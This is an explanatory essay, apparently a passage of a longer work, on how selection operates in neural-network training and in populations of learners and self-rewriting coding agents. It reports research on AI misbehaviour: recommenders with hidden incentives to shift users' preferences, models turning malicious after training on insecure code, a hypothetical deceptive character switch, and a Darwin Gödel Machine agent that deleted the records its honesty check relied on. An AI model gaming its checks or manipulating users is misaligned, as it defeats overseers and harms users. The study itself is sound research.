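Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues introduced dropout in 2012. In its standard form, it switches off a random half of a layer's units at each training step. The finished network uses all the units, with their outputs scaled down to compensate. Each unit still learns from the shared loss, but it has to be useful alongside an unpredictable set of other units.

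In the earlier example, two circuits add their outputs to predict the number 1. Without dropout, once the first circuit's output reaches 0.9, the push on the second falls from 1 to about 0.1. With dropout, the second circuit is on by itself a quarter of the time, when the push is 1, and on with the first a quarter of the time, when the push is 0.1. Averaged over all steps, including those when the second circuit is off, the push is 0.275, down from 0.5 at the start. The second circuit therefore keeps learning, and training ends with both outputs at two-thirds, regardless of which circuit was ahead early on.

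Nitish Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014), in *Dropout*, say that a theory about the role of sex in evolution partly motivated dropout. Livnat, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2008), in *A mixability theory for the role of sex in evolution*, argued that although sexual reproduction breaks up successful combinations of genes, it favours genes that do well in many combinations.

Suppose one version of a gene gives a success of 1.6 with one of four possible partner genes and 0.8 with the other three, while another version gives 1.1 with all of them. Without sex, the combination that gives 1.6 takes over. If sex shuffles the combinations and the four partners are equally common, the first version averages 1.0 and the second averages 1.1, so the second version, a "good mixer" that does well with any partner, spreads. The first version can regain the advantage later if its best partner comes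 to make up more than 37.5% of the partners. Livnat and colleagues likewise found that the preference for good mixers operates while the population is still changing. Dropout, by contrast, keeps shuffling at the same rate until training ends, so a unit can never rely on one partner.

*Algorithms, games, and evolution* (Chastain, Livnat and colleagues, 2014) showed that when selection is weak, a sexually reproducing population evolves as if its genes were players in a game, each using the multiplicative weights algorithm and all receiving the same payoff, as coagents do.

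The comparison with dropout is looser, because units don't reproduce and dropout can also be described as a penalty on large outputs. In the example, the average error under dropout equals the error of the scaled-down network plus a penalty of (a² + b²)/8. We can derive the same two-thirds from this penalty without mentioning partners. The biological theory is a good guide to what dropout favours, but dropout's success is not evidence that units evolve.

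### Races between circuits

Ordinary training can also select between parts that could do the same job. Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen (2022), in *The Neural Race Reduction*, studied simplified networks in which gates determine which pathways carry each input. They derived the course of learning exactly and described it as a race between pathways, which tends to favour those that many inputs share.

To see why, suppose each pathway consists of two equal weights in a row, so that its strength s is their product. Gradient descent in very small steps then changes s at a rate of 2·s·e, where e is the remaining error, so a pathway's growth is proportional to its current strength. One pathway serves two kinds of input, A and B, and another serves only A. The right output is 1 for both kinds of input, and each pathway starts at a strength of 0.01.

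Both kinds of input strengthen the first pathway, so it grows at least twice as fast as the second in percentage terms. By the time the first has grown almost a hundredfold, to nearly 1, the second has grown at most tenfold, to 0.1. The outputs for A are then slightly too high, so training shrinks the second pathway back towards zero. The second pathway could also have handled A, but the first removed the error sooner.

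The term "selection" has a mathematical basis here, because the pathways' shares of the total strength follow the replicator equation, with each pathway's growth rate as its payoff. The pathways compete for the same uncorrected error. The selection criterion comes from the shared loss but isn't identical to it, since it depends on how quickly a pathway learns as well as how well it could eventually perform. The same reasoning may apply to habits that help on many training tasks, including reward-seeking, which Turner's argument doesn't rule out.

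The best experimental evidence comes from *grokking*, in which a network memorises its training examples and, long after its accuracy on them is perfect, starts getting new examples right. Varma, Shah and colleagues studied small networks learning arithmetic in which numbers wrap around like hours on a clock (*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, 2023). They proposed that a memorising circuit forms quickly and a generalising one slowly. *Weight decay*, a common addition to training that shrinks every weight a little at each step, then favours whichever circuit produces confident answers with smaller weights.

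A memorising circuit needs more weight for every extra example, while a generalising circuit doesn't. If memorising took 0.1 units of weight per example and the general rule took 50 units in total, memorising would need less weight below 500 examples and the rule would need less above that.

This explanation makes a surprising prediction that a network that has already learned the general rule should go back to memorising if it is trained further on a small enough set of examples. Varma and colleagues tried this, and accuracy on new examples collapsed. They also found that networks trained on a number of examples near the threshold sometimes generalised late and only partly. Because changing the number of examples reversed the result, there is good reason to think that the generalising circuit was selected for its efficiency. Merely observing that it replaced the memorising circuit would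 not have shown this. It is less clear how far this extends to large language models, which may have many more than two candidate circuits for a task.

Circuits can also help each other. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers (the design behind most language models) to label an image after seeing labelled examples. One strategy was to copy the label from the matching example. Another relied on what the network had memorised about images and labels, but worked only if the right label appeared among the examples. Copying appeared first and then gave way to the second strategy, so the two were competing. But they shared some circuitry, and in this setup copying couldn't emerge quickly unless the second strategy was slowly developing at the same time. The researchers built a simple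 mathematical model of this interaction, which helped them find a setup in which copying appeared and stayed.

The shared circuitry makes the unit of selection hard to identify. If a piece of the network serves both strategies, it can remain when one replaces the other. The strategies gained and lost influence for identifiable reasons, but they weren't separate in the way two hens or two programs are.

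### Whether training produces subagents

A circuit can win a race without having any aims. A *subagent* would be a module whose behaviour we predict best by giving it aims of its own. The 2022 essay *Selection processes for subagents* lists five pressures that might produce several of them in one network:

- **Too little time to plan in sequence.** An animal that may have to fight or flee can prepare both plans at once and choose when it sees how strong the predator is.
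- **A bias towards small circuits.** Training may find several circuits with simple goals more easily than one circuit with a complicated goal.
- **A need to predict other agents.** A network that models a group of people may come to use those models in its own decisions.
- **Demands that vary separately.** If food always matters and predators matter only sometimes, separate subsystems may be easier to learn.
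- **The usefulness of internal critics.** One part may improve results by looking for flaws in another's work.

The essay calls these rough thoughts. It proposes two experiments but reports no results from either. One would withhold a crucial fact until the network's last layer, and the other would make networks deeper while they learn a goal that divides into parts.

Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon tested something close to the fourth pressure by evolving simple logic circuits. They reported in 2005 that the circuits became modular when the goal kept switching between ones built from the same subproblems, but usually didn't when the goal was fixed. However, this was evolution among copies, and the modules computed logical functions and had no preferences. The experiment therefore provides evidence for modularity but little evidence about subagents.

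In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network that had learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always near the top right corner. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. They found eleven channels that tracked the cheese's location, and editing these channels partly redirected the network. This is evidence that the network has more than one goal, depending on the situation, but not that it contains separate agents that each plan for one.

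The maze experiment also suggests that two modules with different aims can persist under a shared loss if both aims lead to the same actions in training, as seeking the cheese and seeking the corner did. Tests on situations unlike those in training are therefore more likely to reveal subagents. The five pressures remain plausible hypotheses, but none has yet been shown to produce subagents in a network trained by gradient descent.

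### Characters as the unit of selection

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), by three researchers at Anthropic, proposes a different unit of selection, the character. On this view, a language model learns to simulate many characters as it learns to predict text, because predicting what people will say or do requires modelling them. *Post-training*, the later stage that turns the model into an assistant, then selects and refines one of these characters, which the paper calls the Assistant.

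In the simplest version of this view, each training example is evidence about which character is speaking. The update multiplies each character's probability by the likelihood that the character would give the trained answer, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. A round of perfect copying uses the same arithmetic, with success in place of that likelihood.

Suppose a model gives a 90% chance that the Assistant is careful, 9% that it is careless and 1% that it is malicious. Without being asked, these characters would write insecure code 1%, 20% and 50% of the time, respectively. After one example of such code, the probabilities become 28%, 56% and 16%. If the user had asked for insecure code and all three characters were equally likely to comply, the probabilities wouldn't change.

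Experiments have found both patterns. Models trained to write insecure code in response to ordinary requests began to say in unrelated conversations that they wanted to harm people. When researchers changed the prompts to ask for insecure code, the same training no longer had this broad effect. Marks and colleagues also cite a study of GPT-4o that found an internal feature controlling the harmful behaviour. The feature was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text, which suggests that training had strengthened something already in the model.

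In Sober's terms, there was selection *for* insecure code and selection *of* malice. Training did not reward a wish to harm people. That wish spread because it came with a character likely to write insecure code, much as population-based training copies a successful learner's other traits along with the one that made it successful. A character can also have goals in a fuller sense than an expert or a circuit does, since the model may represent what the character wants and infer what it would do. But on this account, those goals come from the text the model learned to predict, and the selection criterion explains only why this character was selected.

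Marks and colleagues acknowledge that features carried over from pre-training may be easier to interpret than new ones, which would make the theory look better supported than it is. They also think it is somewhat too strong to say that post-training only chooses among existing characters, because some internal features appear only after post-training. In one study, these were fewer than 1% of the features.

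The selected character also may not account for all of an assistant's goal-directed behaviour. In one test, researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was about to flip a coin. Heads meant a probability problem, which the model prefers, and tails meant a request to help poison a city's water. The model continued the user's message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many versions of the test, the model from before post-training usually gave the two outcomes about equal chances. The Assistant's preferences had affected text that was supposed to be the user's. Marks and colleagues say this could mean that the underlying model has preferences of its own, or that the Assistant's traits leak into other characters.

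Training could also select a rule for switching between characters. In one hypothetical example, a model can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to answer questions well but to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play a version of Alice who lies, or to play an honest Alice most of the time and switch to Bob when someone mentions those Olympics. In the second case, the assistant would deceive its users even though neither character was dishonest, because Bob doesn't know what happened.

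## Experiments that select among whole learners

Selection among characters happens inside one model, so researchers have to infer which character has become stronger. When training copies whole networks, researchers can record every copy and change the copying rule without changing the rest of the training. Krueger and colleagues used this approach in 2020, adding copying to learners that ignored future rewards and checking whether the learners began to act as if those rewards mattered. They describe their tests as the first published way to find out whether a learning algorithm hides or reveals an incentive.

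### A game against one's past self

The main test adapts the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player earns more by defecting, but both earn less if both defect than if both cooperate. In this version, a single learner plays against its own previous move.

| | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected on the last step | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated on the last step | 1/2 | 0 |

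Whatever the learner did on the previous step, defecting now earns 1/2 more than cooperating but lowers the next reward by 1. Always defecting earns −1/2 a step, while always cooperating earns 0. So a learner that values the next reward at more than half of the current one should cooperate. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) finds something similar for groups of self-interested learners, which can come to cooperate if they value the future over short-term temptation.

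Krueger and colleagues gave the next reward no weight because they wanted the learner to defect. Defecting corresponds to a recommender that only predicts clicks, and cooperating corresponds to one that makes its audience easier to predict later.

Each learner had one adjustable number, which set its chance of cooperating. Learners that trained alone almost always came to defect. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which replaces the worst learners with copies of the best after each training interval. It scored learners by their reward on the interval's last step. The rewards and the inner training stayed the same, but the learners now often cooperated. Cooperation required a large population and a short interval.

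To see why, let c be a learner's chance of cooperating. If c has stayed the same for two steps, the learner's expected reward is

c − c/2 − 1/2 = (c − 1)/2

The first term comes from its last move and the second from its current one. Inner training considers only the current move, so it lowers c. The ranking reflects both moves, so copying favours learners with a higher c. In the Price equation, the selection term is positive and the transmission term is negative. Short intervals give copying more chances to outweigh training, and large populations are more likely to contain a learner that happens to cooperate unusually often.

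The effect appeared even when copying happened after every step, so the outer loop's time horizon was no longer than the inner loop's. Suppose five learners all cooperate, each earning 0, and copying replaces one learner per step. Then one learner switches to defecting.

1. The defector earns 1/2, the best score, and a copy of it replaces a cooperator.
2. The copy takes over a game in which the last move was to cooperate, so it also earns 1/2. The original defector now follows its own defection and earns −1/2. The copy replaces it, which changes nothing.
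3. Both defectors now follow their own defections and earn −1/2, so a cooperator replaces one of them.
4. The new cooperator inherits the cost of its predecessor's defection and earns −1. Another cooperator replaces it, which again changes nothing.
5. The remaining defector has the worst score, and a cooperator replaces it.

Krueger and colleagues describe the first two steps of a cycle and say that it then repeats, but under their reward table the defectors die out. A lone cooperator among defectors, by contrast, earns −1 and disappears before it can benefit from having cooperated. The learners in the experiment started with widely varying probabilities of cooperating, so cooperation didn't have to spread from a single learner.

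Two control experiments tested the possible causes separately. In one, the outer loop was a policy gradient method that maximised total reward over the interval. It produced cooperation only when the interval was longer than one step, which shows that a longer horizon is enough by itself to produce cooperation. The other used Q-learning with no outer loop and no weight on future rewards. Because this learner usually repeats its last move, it mostly experiences cooperating after it has cooperated and defecting after it has defected, so its estimates for the two actions can end up almost equal. It cooperated 80–90% of the time in three of five runs, and in a larger set it mostly cooperated in 10 of 30 runs. This happened only when Krueger and colleagues gave the learner an invented memory of a defection that brought a low reward and started the game as if it had just cooperated; without that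 kind of start, it always learned to defect.

The same pattern appeared in a prediction task. The learner had to guess two random numbers, and the best guess for each was 0. If it guessed above 0.5 for one of them, the other became perfectly predictable on the next step. Ordinary training kept the guesses near 0, but learners in large populations with copying often guessed one number less accurately, which made the other easier to predict.

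This is strong evidence that a copying rule can spread a behaviour that training discourages, because the comparison changed only the outer loop. There is also a good case that cooperation had a function in the historical sense, since learners were copied because cooperation had raised their scores. But this isn't evidence that the learners had goals, because a learner that consists of one probability can't represent the next step's reward, let alone plan for it.

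### Moving learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues also tested a remedy, *context swapping*. They ran as many copies of the game as there were learners and moved every learner to the next copy after each step. When a learner cooperates, the benefit then goes to whichever learner arrives next. A learner's expected reward becomes

c′ − c/2 − 1/2

where c′ is the previous occupant's chance of cooperating. A learner's own cooperation now only lowers its score and helps a rival. This is the opposite of caging Muir's birds with their relatives, which kept the benefits of restraint within the family.

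Swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the level of learners that trained alone, except in small populations with short intervals. With ten learners and copying after every step, up to 20% of moves were still cooperative. This may be because copying soon makes the learners in a small population alike, so the next learner to arrive is often a copy of the one that cooperated.

The method hides an incentive without forbidding the behaviour, which could still occur by accident. Krueger and colleagues think this is often preferable to forbidding it. If a recommender had an incentive to keep its users' views fixed, rather than just no incentive to change them, it might work against users who change their minds for good reasons.

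### A simulated news recommender

In their next experiment, which was closer to the case that motivated the work, Krueger and colleagues simulated ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step a user arrived, the recommender put one article at the top, and the user clicked on an article. Users became more loyal to the service the more the top article interested them, and seeing it always increased their interest in its topic. The recommender was a small network that learned to predict clicks. They ran 20 trials with copying and 20 without, using matching random starting points. In the trials with copying, 20 recommenders went through copying by accuracy every ten steps.

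With copying, accuracy improved faster, but users' interests and the mix of users also changed faster, and interests changed more overall. Faster learning might have explained this, so the researchers compared recommenders at the same accuracy. Users changed less with copying than without it when accuracy was below about 60%, and more when it was above. The researchers suggest that only fairly strong recommenders can take advantage of the incentive.

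The result is weaker than the one from the game. Recommendations change users by design in the simulation, so it can test only whether copying makes the change faster or larger. The mix of users usually narrowed to a single type within a few hundred steps. The results also depended on starting with a nearly even mix of users and on loyalty changing faster than interests.

Context swapping didn't work for the recommenders. In the game, every copy of the environment posed the same problem, so a learner could move without losing anything. But each recommender shapes its own audience, and as the audiences' tastes diverge, what a recommender learned from one may not be useful with another. Without copying, swapping mainly slowed learning, and with copying it had no noticeable effect on how much the users changed.

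Later work has tried penalising unwanted changes in users' preferences directly. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, point out that a recommender trained on long-term results has a direct incentive to make users easier to satisfy, even without an outer loop. They use past interactions to model how users' preferences change, then penalise recommenders for pushing preferences outside a range that someone has judged safe, such as the changes expected without the recommender's influence. The method worked in simulations. Unlike context swapping, it doesn't require interchangeable audiences, but it needs an accurate model of users and a decision about which changes are acceptable.

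### Copying that favours quick gains

In the game, copying made short-sighted learners act as if the future mattered. When engineers use population-based training to improve performance, copying often favors short-term gains instead, because the interval between copying steps is usually a small part of a long training run.

The clearest case involves the step size of gradient descent. Networks usually learn best if the steps stay large for much of training and then shrink. But shrinking them improves performance immediately at any stage, so a learner that does it early outranks the others and gets copied. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (Dalibard and Jaderberg, 2021) reports that on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, networks that followed the step sizes found by ordinary population-based training reached 71.7% accuracy, compared with 76.6% for step sizes experts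 tuned by hand.

The remedy was to change the selection criterion for some learners. These competed on how fast their networks improved when training continued with another group's settings, while others still competed on current accuracy. This raised accuracy to 76.5%. The method assumes that, of two networks with similar performance and settings, the one improving faster will end up better.

Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training*, varied the interval between rounds of copying. They trained 32 learners to control simulated bodies, with copying after every million steps, and compared them with 32 independent learners that had random settings and never copied one another. On a two-legged walker, the copying group led by 3,822 to 3,309 after 50 million steps. After a billion steps it had reached 3,870, while the best independent learner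 had reached 7,005. By then the copying group was behind on four of the five bodies. In one run with a humanoid body, the copying learners stopped improving after 340 million steps. Doulazmi and colleagues attribute this to learners getting stuck in attractive behaviours such as running on one leg, because any change of gait lowers the score at first.

Most of the longer copying intervals they tried did better than no copying, though the best interval depended on the body. They also ran learners with identical, fixed settings, so copying could spread only weights. Copying still sometimes did worse than independent training, because the population filled up with near-copies of one learner and lost the variation it needed. Their own method runs groups with different intervals side by side. Groups with long intervals can copy weights, but not settings, from groups with short ones, which protects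 them from step sizes that shrank too early. This method scored 9,545 on the walker.

*Two-Time-Scale Learning Dynamics* (Borghi, Im and Pareschi, 2026) helps to explain these failures with a mathematical model. In the model, if training settles before much copying happens, settings spread according to their average fitness after training, under an equation closely related to the replicator equation. The population then moves towards the best settings, provided there is a single best one and selection is strong enough. In the failures above, copying happened long before training had settled, so settings spread according to their early results.

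Choosing a population size for good performance can also conflict with avoiding hidden incentives. *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (2017), which introduced the method, found that populations of ten or fewer gave more variable and sometimes poorer results. But in the game against one's past self, larger populations brought out the unwanted behaviour.

### Copying language models during training

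*Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (Xu, Petrenko and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to language models trained by reinforcement learning on tasks with automatically checkable answers. It compared eight models that could copy one another with eight that trained independently for the same length of time. A third group could copy one another but never changed their settings, which separates the effect of copying from that of searching for better settings. The table gives average accuracy on unseen puzzles late in training.

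| | Well-tuned starting settings | Poor starting settings |
|---|---|---|
| Independent training | 75.4% | 40.9% |
| Copying only | 77.7% | 70.1% |
| Copying and altered settings | 77.6% | 76.4% |

With poor settings, copying alone accounted for most of the gain, even though every model had the same settings. Independent models improved at first and then deteriorated, and choosing the best of eight finished runs by validation score gave only 45.9% on the unseen puzzles. Repeated copying did better because it kept replacing models that had begun to fail with models that had not.

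Two details of the design show how easily a selection criterion can differ from what an engineer intends. The usual practice is to compare each learner's latest version. Xu and colleagues note that this favours learners that use more computing time over learners that use it efficiently, so they compared models at equal running times. They also let the process alter some settings, such as how randomly a model picks words, that affect its answers during evaluation but not its training. A model could therefore rise in the ranking without having learned anything more. They measured success at the tasks, so we can't tell from the experiment whether copying also spread unwanted behaviour.

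### Rewards selected by the group's score

In all of these experiments, a learner's own score determined whether it was copied. Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018), in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, split each learner into two parts with different criteria. A *policy network* chose actions. A small *reward network* added a bonus or penalty to the reward from which the policy learned, based on how much each player had recently earned.

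Five learners at a time, drawn from a population of 50, played one of two games. In Cleanup, apples grow only if someone leaves the orchard to clean a polluted water supply, and cleaning earns nothing. In Harvest, apples grow back more slowly when few are left nearby, so players who pick quickly ruin the orchard for everyone. The researchers varied the reward networks and how players were matched.

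| Reward network | Score that decided its copying | Choice of partners | Total reward for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | Random | Near 0 in Cleanup, about 400 in Harvest |
| None | – | Similar cooperativeness | No improvement |
| One per player | The player's own | Random | No improvement in Cleanup, moderate in Harvest |
| One per player | The player's own | Similar cooperativeness | Very high |
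| One shared by all five | The group's total | Random | Very high |

Policy networks were always copied according to individual score, including in the last row. Selecting only the reward networks by the group's total score was enough to produce cooperation, without identifying cooperative players and grouping them. The evolved rewards also suited each game. In Cleanup, it was roughly enough for players to find others' earnings rewarding, while Harvest seemed to need a more complicated rule that discouraged overpicking.

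The successful reward networks differed from the individual ones both in being shared by all five players and in being copied according to the group's total. The robot experiments varied relatedness and scoring separately, but Wang and colleagues changed both together, so their comparison can't show whether both changes were necessary. Every player also had perfect information about the others' earnings, which real systems rarely have.

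Selection comes closer to producing goals here than it did in the game against one's past self. The reward network determines what the policy learns to achieve over many steps, so a group-level criterion can change an individual learner's goal, in Butlin's sense. As Turner's argument implies, this still doesn't show that the policy represents other players' welfare.

Matching cooperators with one another helped only when players also had reward networks. *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (2026) later analysed mathematically how choosing partners changes what policy gradient learners learn, and found that the learning rate is crucial to whether clusters of cooperators form.

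Rewards can also depend on relatedness when no learner is copied. *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé, 2025) gave each of 64 learners a different string of six genes. A learner's reward was its own payoff plus its opponent's payoff multiplied by h, the fraction of genes they shared. If cooperating lowers the learner's own payoff by c and raises its opponent's by b, it changes the learner's reward by hb − c. The learners ignored future rewards, and they cooperated with the opponents for which hb exceeded c, as Hamilton's rule predicts. When each learner received only its own payoff, all defected. The reward formula contains Hamilton's rule, so the agreement is unsurprising, but the experiment confirms that learning without copying responds to shared rewards much as selection among copies does.

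An experimenter who selects among groups must also choose how to score them. *Cooperation guides evolution in a minimal model of biological evolution* (2025) compared groups scored by the sum of their members' fitness with groups scored by their fittest member. Median fitness reached 48.5 under the first rule and 149 under the second. One likely reason is that a weak member doesn't lower the group's score under the second rule, so unpromising variants survive long enough to evolve into fitter ones.

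### Paying each learner for the difference it makes

Wang and colleagues let evolution find a reward that made individual learning serve the group. Engineers can also calculate one. A *difference reward* is the team's result minus what the result would have been without the learner:

Dᵢ = G(z) − G(z₋ᵢ)

Here G is the team's score, z is what everyone did, and z₋ᵢ is the same situation with learner i's contribution removed. The second term doesn't depend on what learner i does, so any change in its behaviour that raises Dᵢ raises the team's score by the same amount. *Analysing Congestion Problems in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) gives this alignment as one of the method's two aims. The other is to reduce how much everyone else's actions affect a learner's reward.

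*Adaptive reinforcement learning of multi-agent ethically-aligned behaviours* (2023) explains the alternatives using a task in which robots take bags of waste to a bin. Suppose there are three robots, and together they deliver ten bags. Robot A delivers eight. Robot B delivers none, but it clears a path for A, which would deliver only three without B's help. Robot C delivers two but gets in the way of A, which would deliver eleven if C were absent.

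| | Own deliveries | Team's total | Team's total without this robot | Difference reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot A | 8 | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| Robot B | 0 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Robot C | 2 | 10 | 11 | −1 |

If each robot is rewarded only for its own deliveries, B has no incentive to clear the path, and C has an incentive to keep getting in the way. If all three receive the team's total, their incentives align, but C can't tell from a reward of 10 that it is doing harm. The difference reward credits B for helping and slightly penalizes C.

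David Wolpert, Kevin Wheeler and Kagan Tumer compared the three approaches in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems* (1999). Each learner chose a night of the week to visit a bar that was best when moderately full. With a team reward, the group reached the best arrangement, but it took 1,250 simulated weeks in one version, five times as long as with a difference-type reward, and 6,500 weeks in another. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, a longer account of the same work, explains that a team reward becomes noisier as the group grows, while the difference-type reward is much less affected.

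The third approach divided each night's value equally among those who came. The group did badly and got worse as the learners got better at earning credit, because an extra visitor to a crowded bar collects a share even if the visit lowers the night's total value. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Decentralized Learnable Reward Shaping* (2025) makes the general point that even the best individually shaped rewards need not lead to the best result for the team.

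Difference rewards have a weakness when learners can replace one another. Suppose a team earns 10 if at least one of two robots opens a gate, and both open it. Removing either robot would not change the team's reward, so each has a difference reward of 0, and if opening the gate takes any effort, both may stop. *Shapley values* deal with this by averaging what each learner adds over every order in which the team could assemble, which gives each robot 5. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) uses them to divide credit in teams of language models that plan and carry out tasks. *Multi-level Advantage Credit Assignment for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead assigns credit to subsets of learners whose cooperation produced a reward.

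Teams of language models have made this a practical problem again. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) describes a persistent difficulty with "lazy agents", which contribute little and rely on others. *GeoDisaster* (2026) traces a related problem to shared rewards, under which training strengthens everything an agent did, including a mistake that its teammates fixed. This is true of a single update, but the theorem about coagents implies that, on average, a shared reward neither strengthens nor weakens the tendency to make a mistake that teammates always fix without reducing the reward, so carelessness can persist.

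Several researchers have therefore tried to isolate each agent's contribution. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) compares the team's answer with its answer when one agent is missing. This often helped pairs of models with mathematics problems, but the gains varied by model and dataset. *The Trace Is the State* (2026) uses the shared written record through which such teams work. Researchers can restart the team from any point in that record with a different message and see what changes.

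*COSAC* (2026) varied both what earned the reward and who got the credit, in teams of four small models that answered ten science questions in turn. When the team had to agree on the correct answer, crediting agents separately gave a final reward of 0.910, compared with 0.838 for the rival method MA-GRPO, though the error ranges slightly overlap. When the reward depended on each agent's own correctness, MA-GRPO finished slightly ahead, again with overlapping error ranges.

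Rewarding agents separately doesn't always improve results. *Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) trained several agents to each describe one region of a scan and another to write the report. Difference rewards, which credit each agent for its estimated contribution, gave slightly worse clinical results than a single reward for the whole team. The shared reward was good enough because the task had few steps and a fixed division of labour, and the estimates of each agent's contribution were noisy.

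## Experiments with groups of language-model agents

A group of language-model agents can change a great deal even when the models' weights stay fixed. An *agent* is a language model plus a program that lets it run code, use tools and work through many steps. Agents that share a model can have different programs or instructions. Researchers can copy these programs and instructions, and agents can copy one another.

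### Weights, text and behaviour

Copying weights, as population-based training does, is exact, so every habit in the network comes along.

An agent's text includes its code, its instructions and any advice it leaves for others. A computer copies this text exactly, but in most of these experiments a language model then rewrites it, and the model's own tendencies affect the new version. The changes made by rewriting belong to the transmission term of the Price equation, and they can go in the same direction every generation. *Inheritance as an Admission Test for LLM Prompt Merge Operators* (2026) therefore measures how closely new prompts resemble their parents. In its model, prompts compete, a merging method adds new ones and low-ranked ones tend to drop out, while the language model's weights stay fixed.

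Behaviour passes from one agent to another when the second sees what the first did and does something similar, perhaps in entirely new code. The behaviour lasts only while the example, or some record of it, is available. Agents that run on the same model also tend to behave alike without copying each other, so showing imitation requires comparing them with agents that never saw the example.

### Coding agents that rewrite themselves

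*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) started with one simple coding agent that could run commands and edit files, then repeated four steps.

1. It picked a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few children.
2. The parent studied the logs of its own attempts at programming tasks, proposed an improvement to its own program and wrote it.
3. The system tested the resulting child on programming tasks.
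4. The child joined the archive if it ran and could still edit code.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of a sample from SWE-bench, a set of repair tasks from real software projects, compared with 20% for the original agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

The unit copied was the agent's program, since all the agents used the same language models. The stated objective was an agent better at programming and therefore better at improving itself. Agents were selected for their benchmark score and for the ability to edit code, without which they could have no offspring. The changes that spread were mostly useful, such as tools for editing part of a file and a routine that made several attempts at a task and chose the best. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model it had not evolved with, the evolved program solved 59.5% of the SWE-bench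 tasks, compared with 19% for the original program, which would be unlikely if it had merely adapted to the quirks of one model.

Two controls support the view that copying mattered. Progress soon slowed when the original agent made all the modifications. When the system kept only the latest version, one bad change made later improvements harder. The best agent's lineage included two versions that scored worse than their parents and that a stricter rule might have discarded.

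Zhang and colleagues also used the system on a different fault. The language model sometimes wrote out a command and its result without having run the command. They scored how well the agents avoided this, using records kept by the agents' own programs. One agent got a perfect score after only two modifications in its lineage, but it still had the fault. It had removed the records that the check relied on, despite an instruction to leave them alone. Another agent made real progress and scored 1.67 out of 2.

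Like Eurisko's H59, the first agent could alter the records that determined its credit. It is unclear whether the agent cheated on purpose. A language model wrote the change, and a language model can understand what a check is for, but the comments in the new code describe the change as a switch to a more structured format. Selection would have favoured the change whether or not the agent meant to cheat. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the checking code from the agents. They report that such exploits were more frequent when the code was visible, but they give no rates.

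### Judging an agent by its descendants

An agent that programs well may still produce weak descendants. For example, a change might raise its score but leave its code too tangled for later versions to improve. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) therefore choose parents by the success rate of their whole *clade*, which is an agent and all its descendants. This rate is the total number of tasks the clade's members have solved divided by the total number they have attempted.

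Suppose agent A solves six tasks out of ten, and its three children solve four, three and three. Agent B solves only four, but its children solve five, six and seven. The Darwin machine favours A over B as a parent, by 60% to 40%. The Huxley machine favours B, because B's clade has solved 22 of 40 tasks and A's has solved 16. (In practice it draws at random from a range of plausible success rates for each clade, so clades with few tests still get a chance.)

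The replicator is still the agent's program, but the unit whose success counts is now a lineage. Dairy breeders similarly judge a bull by his daughters' milk. A change that makes code easier to modify can lead to more offspring for the agent that wrote it, even if it never helps that agent solve a task. The Darwin machine rewards such a change only through the children that benefit from it.

Scoring clades does not protect against a trick that descendants inherit. If the agent that defeated the check had passed on its altered records, its whole clade would have scored well.

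Wang and colleagues tested how well each measure predicted the best score among an agent's descendants, excluding results that would have made the prediction circular. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, with more weight given to predictions based on more tests, the correlation was 0.78 for the clade measure and 0.29 for the Darwin machine's. Without the weighting, the correlations were 0.51 and 0.41. On Polyglot, the gap was large with or without weighting.

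The benchmark results are less decisive. Both machines began with an agent that solved 40% of the 60 tasks. The Huxley machine reached 56.7% and the Darwin machine 53.3%, a difference of two tasks. On Polyglot, both started at 20.3%, and the Huxley machine reached 30.5% and the Darwin machine 27.1%. The Huxley machine used less than half as much computing time as the Darwin machine on the first benchmark and about a seventh as much on Polyglot. But it also tests agents one task at a time, so that weak new agents don't use up the budget, and it runs more of its work in parallel. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the advantage came from changing the unit. In a longer run on all 500 tasks of the first benchmark, the Huxley machine raised a stronger starting agent from 53.2% to 61.4%.

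Later systems have changed what passes between agents:

- **Lessons from another lineage.** Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, keep selection by clade, but an agent that fails a task can also study how an agent from another lineage handled it. It then writes its own version of whatever worked. Unlike crossover in genetic programming, this transfers an example and no code. With a small Qwen model, the score on Polyglot rose from 50.8% to 93.3%. One drawback for anyone tracing credit is that a clade can now succeed with a method that another clade invented.
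- **Groups as parents.** In *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026), several agents together form the parent. Each modifies itself after reading the pooled records of all of them, and the result is an offspring group of the same size.
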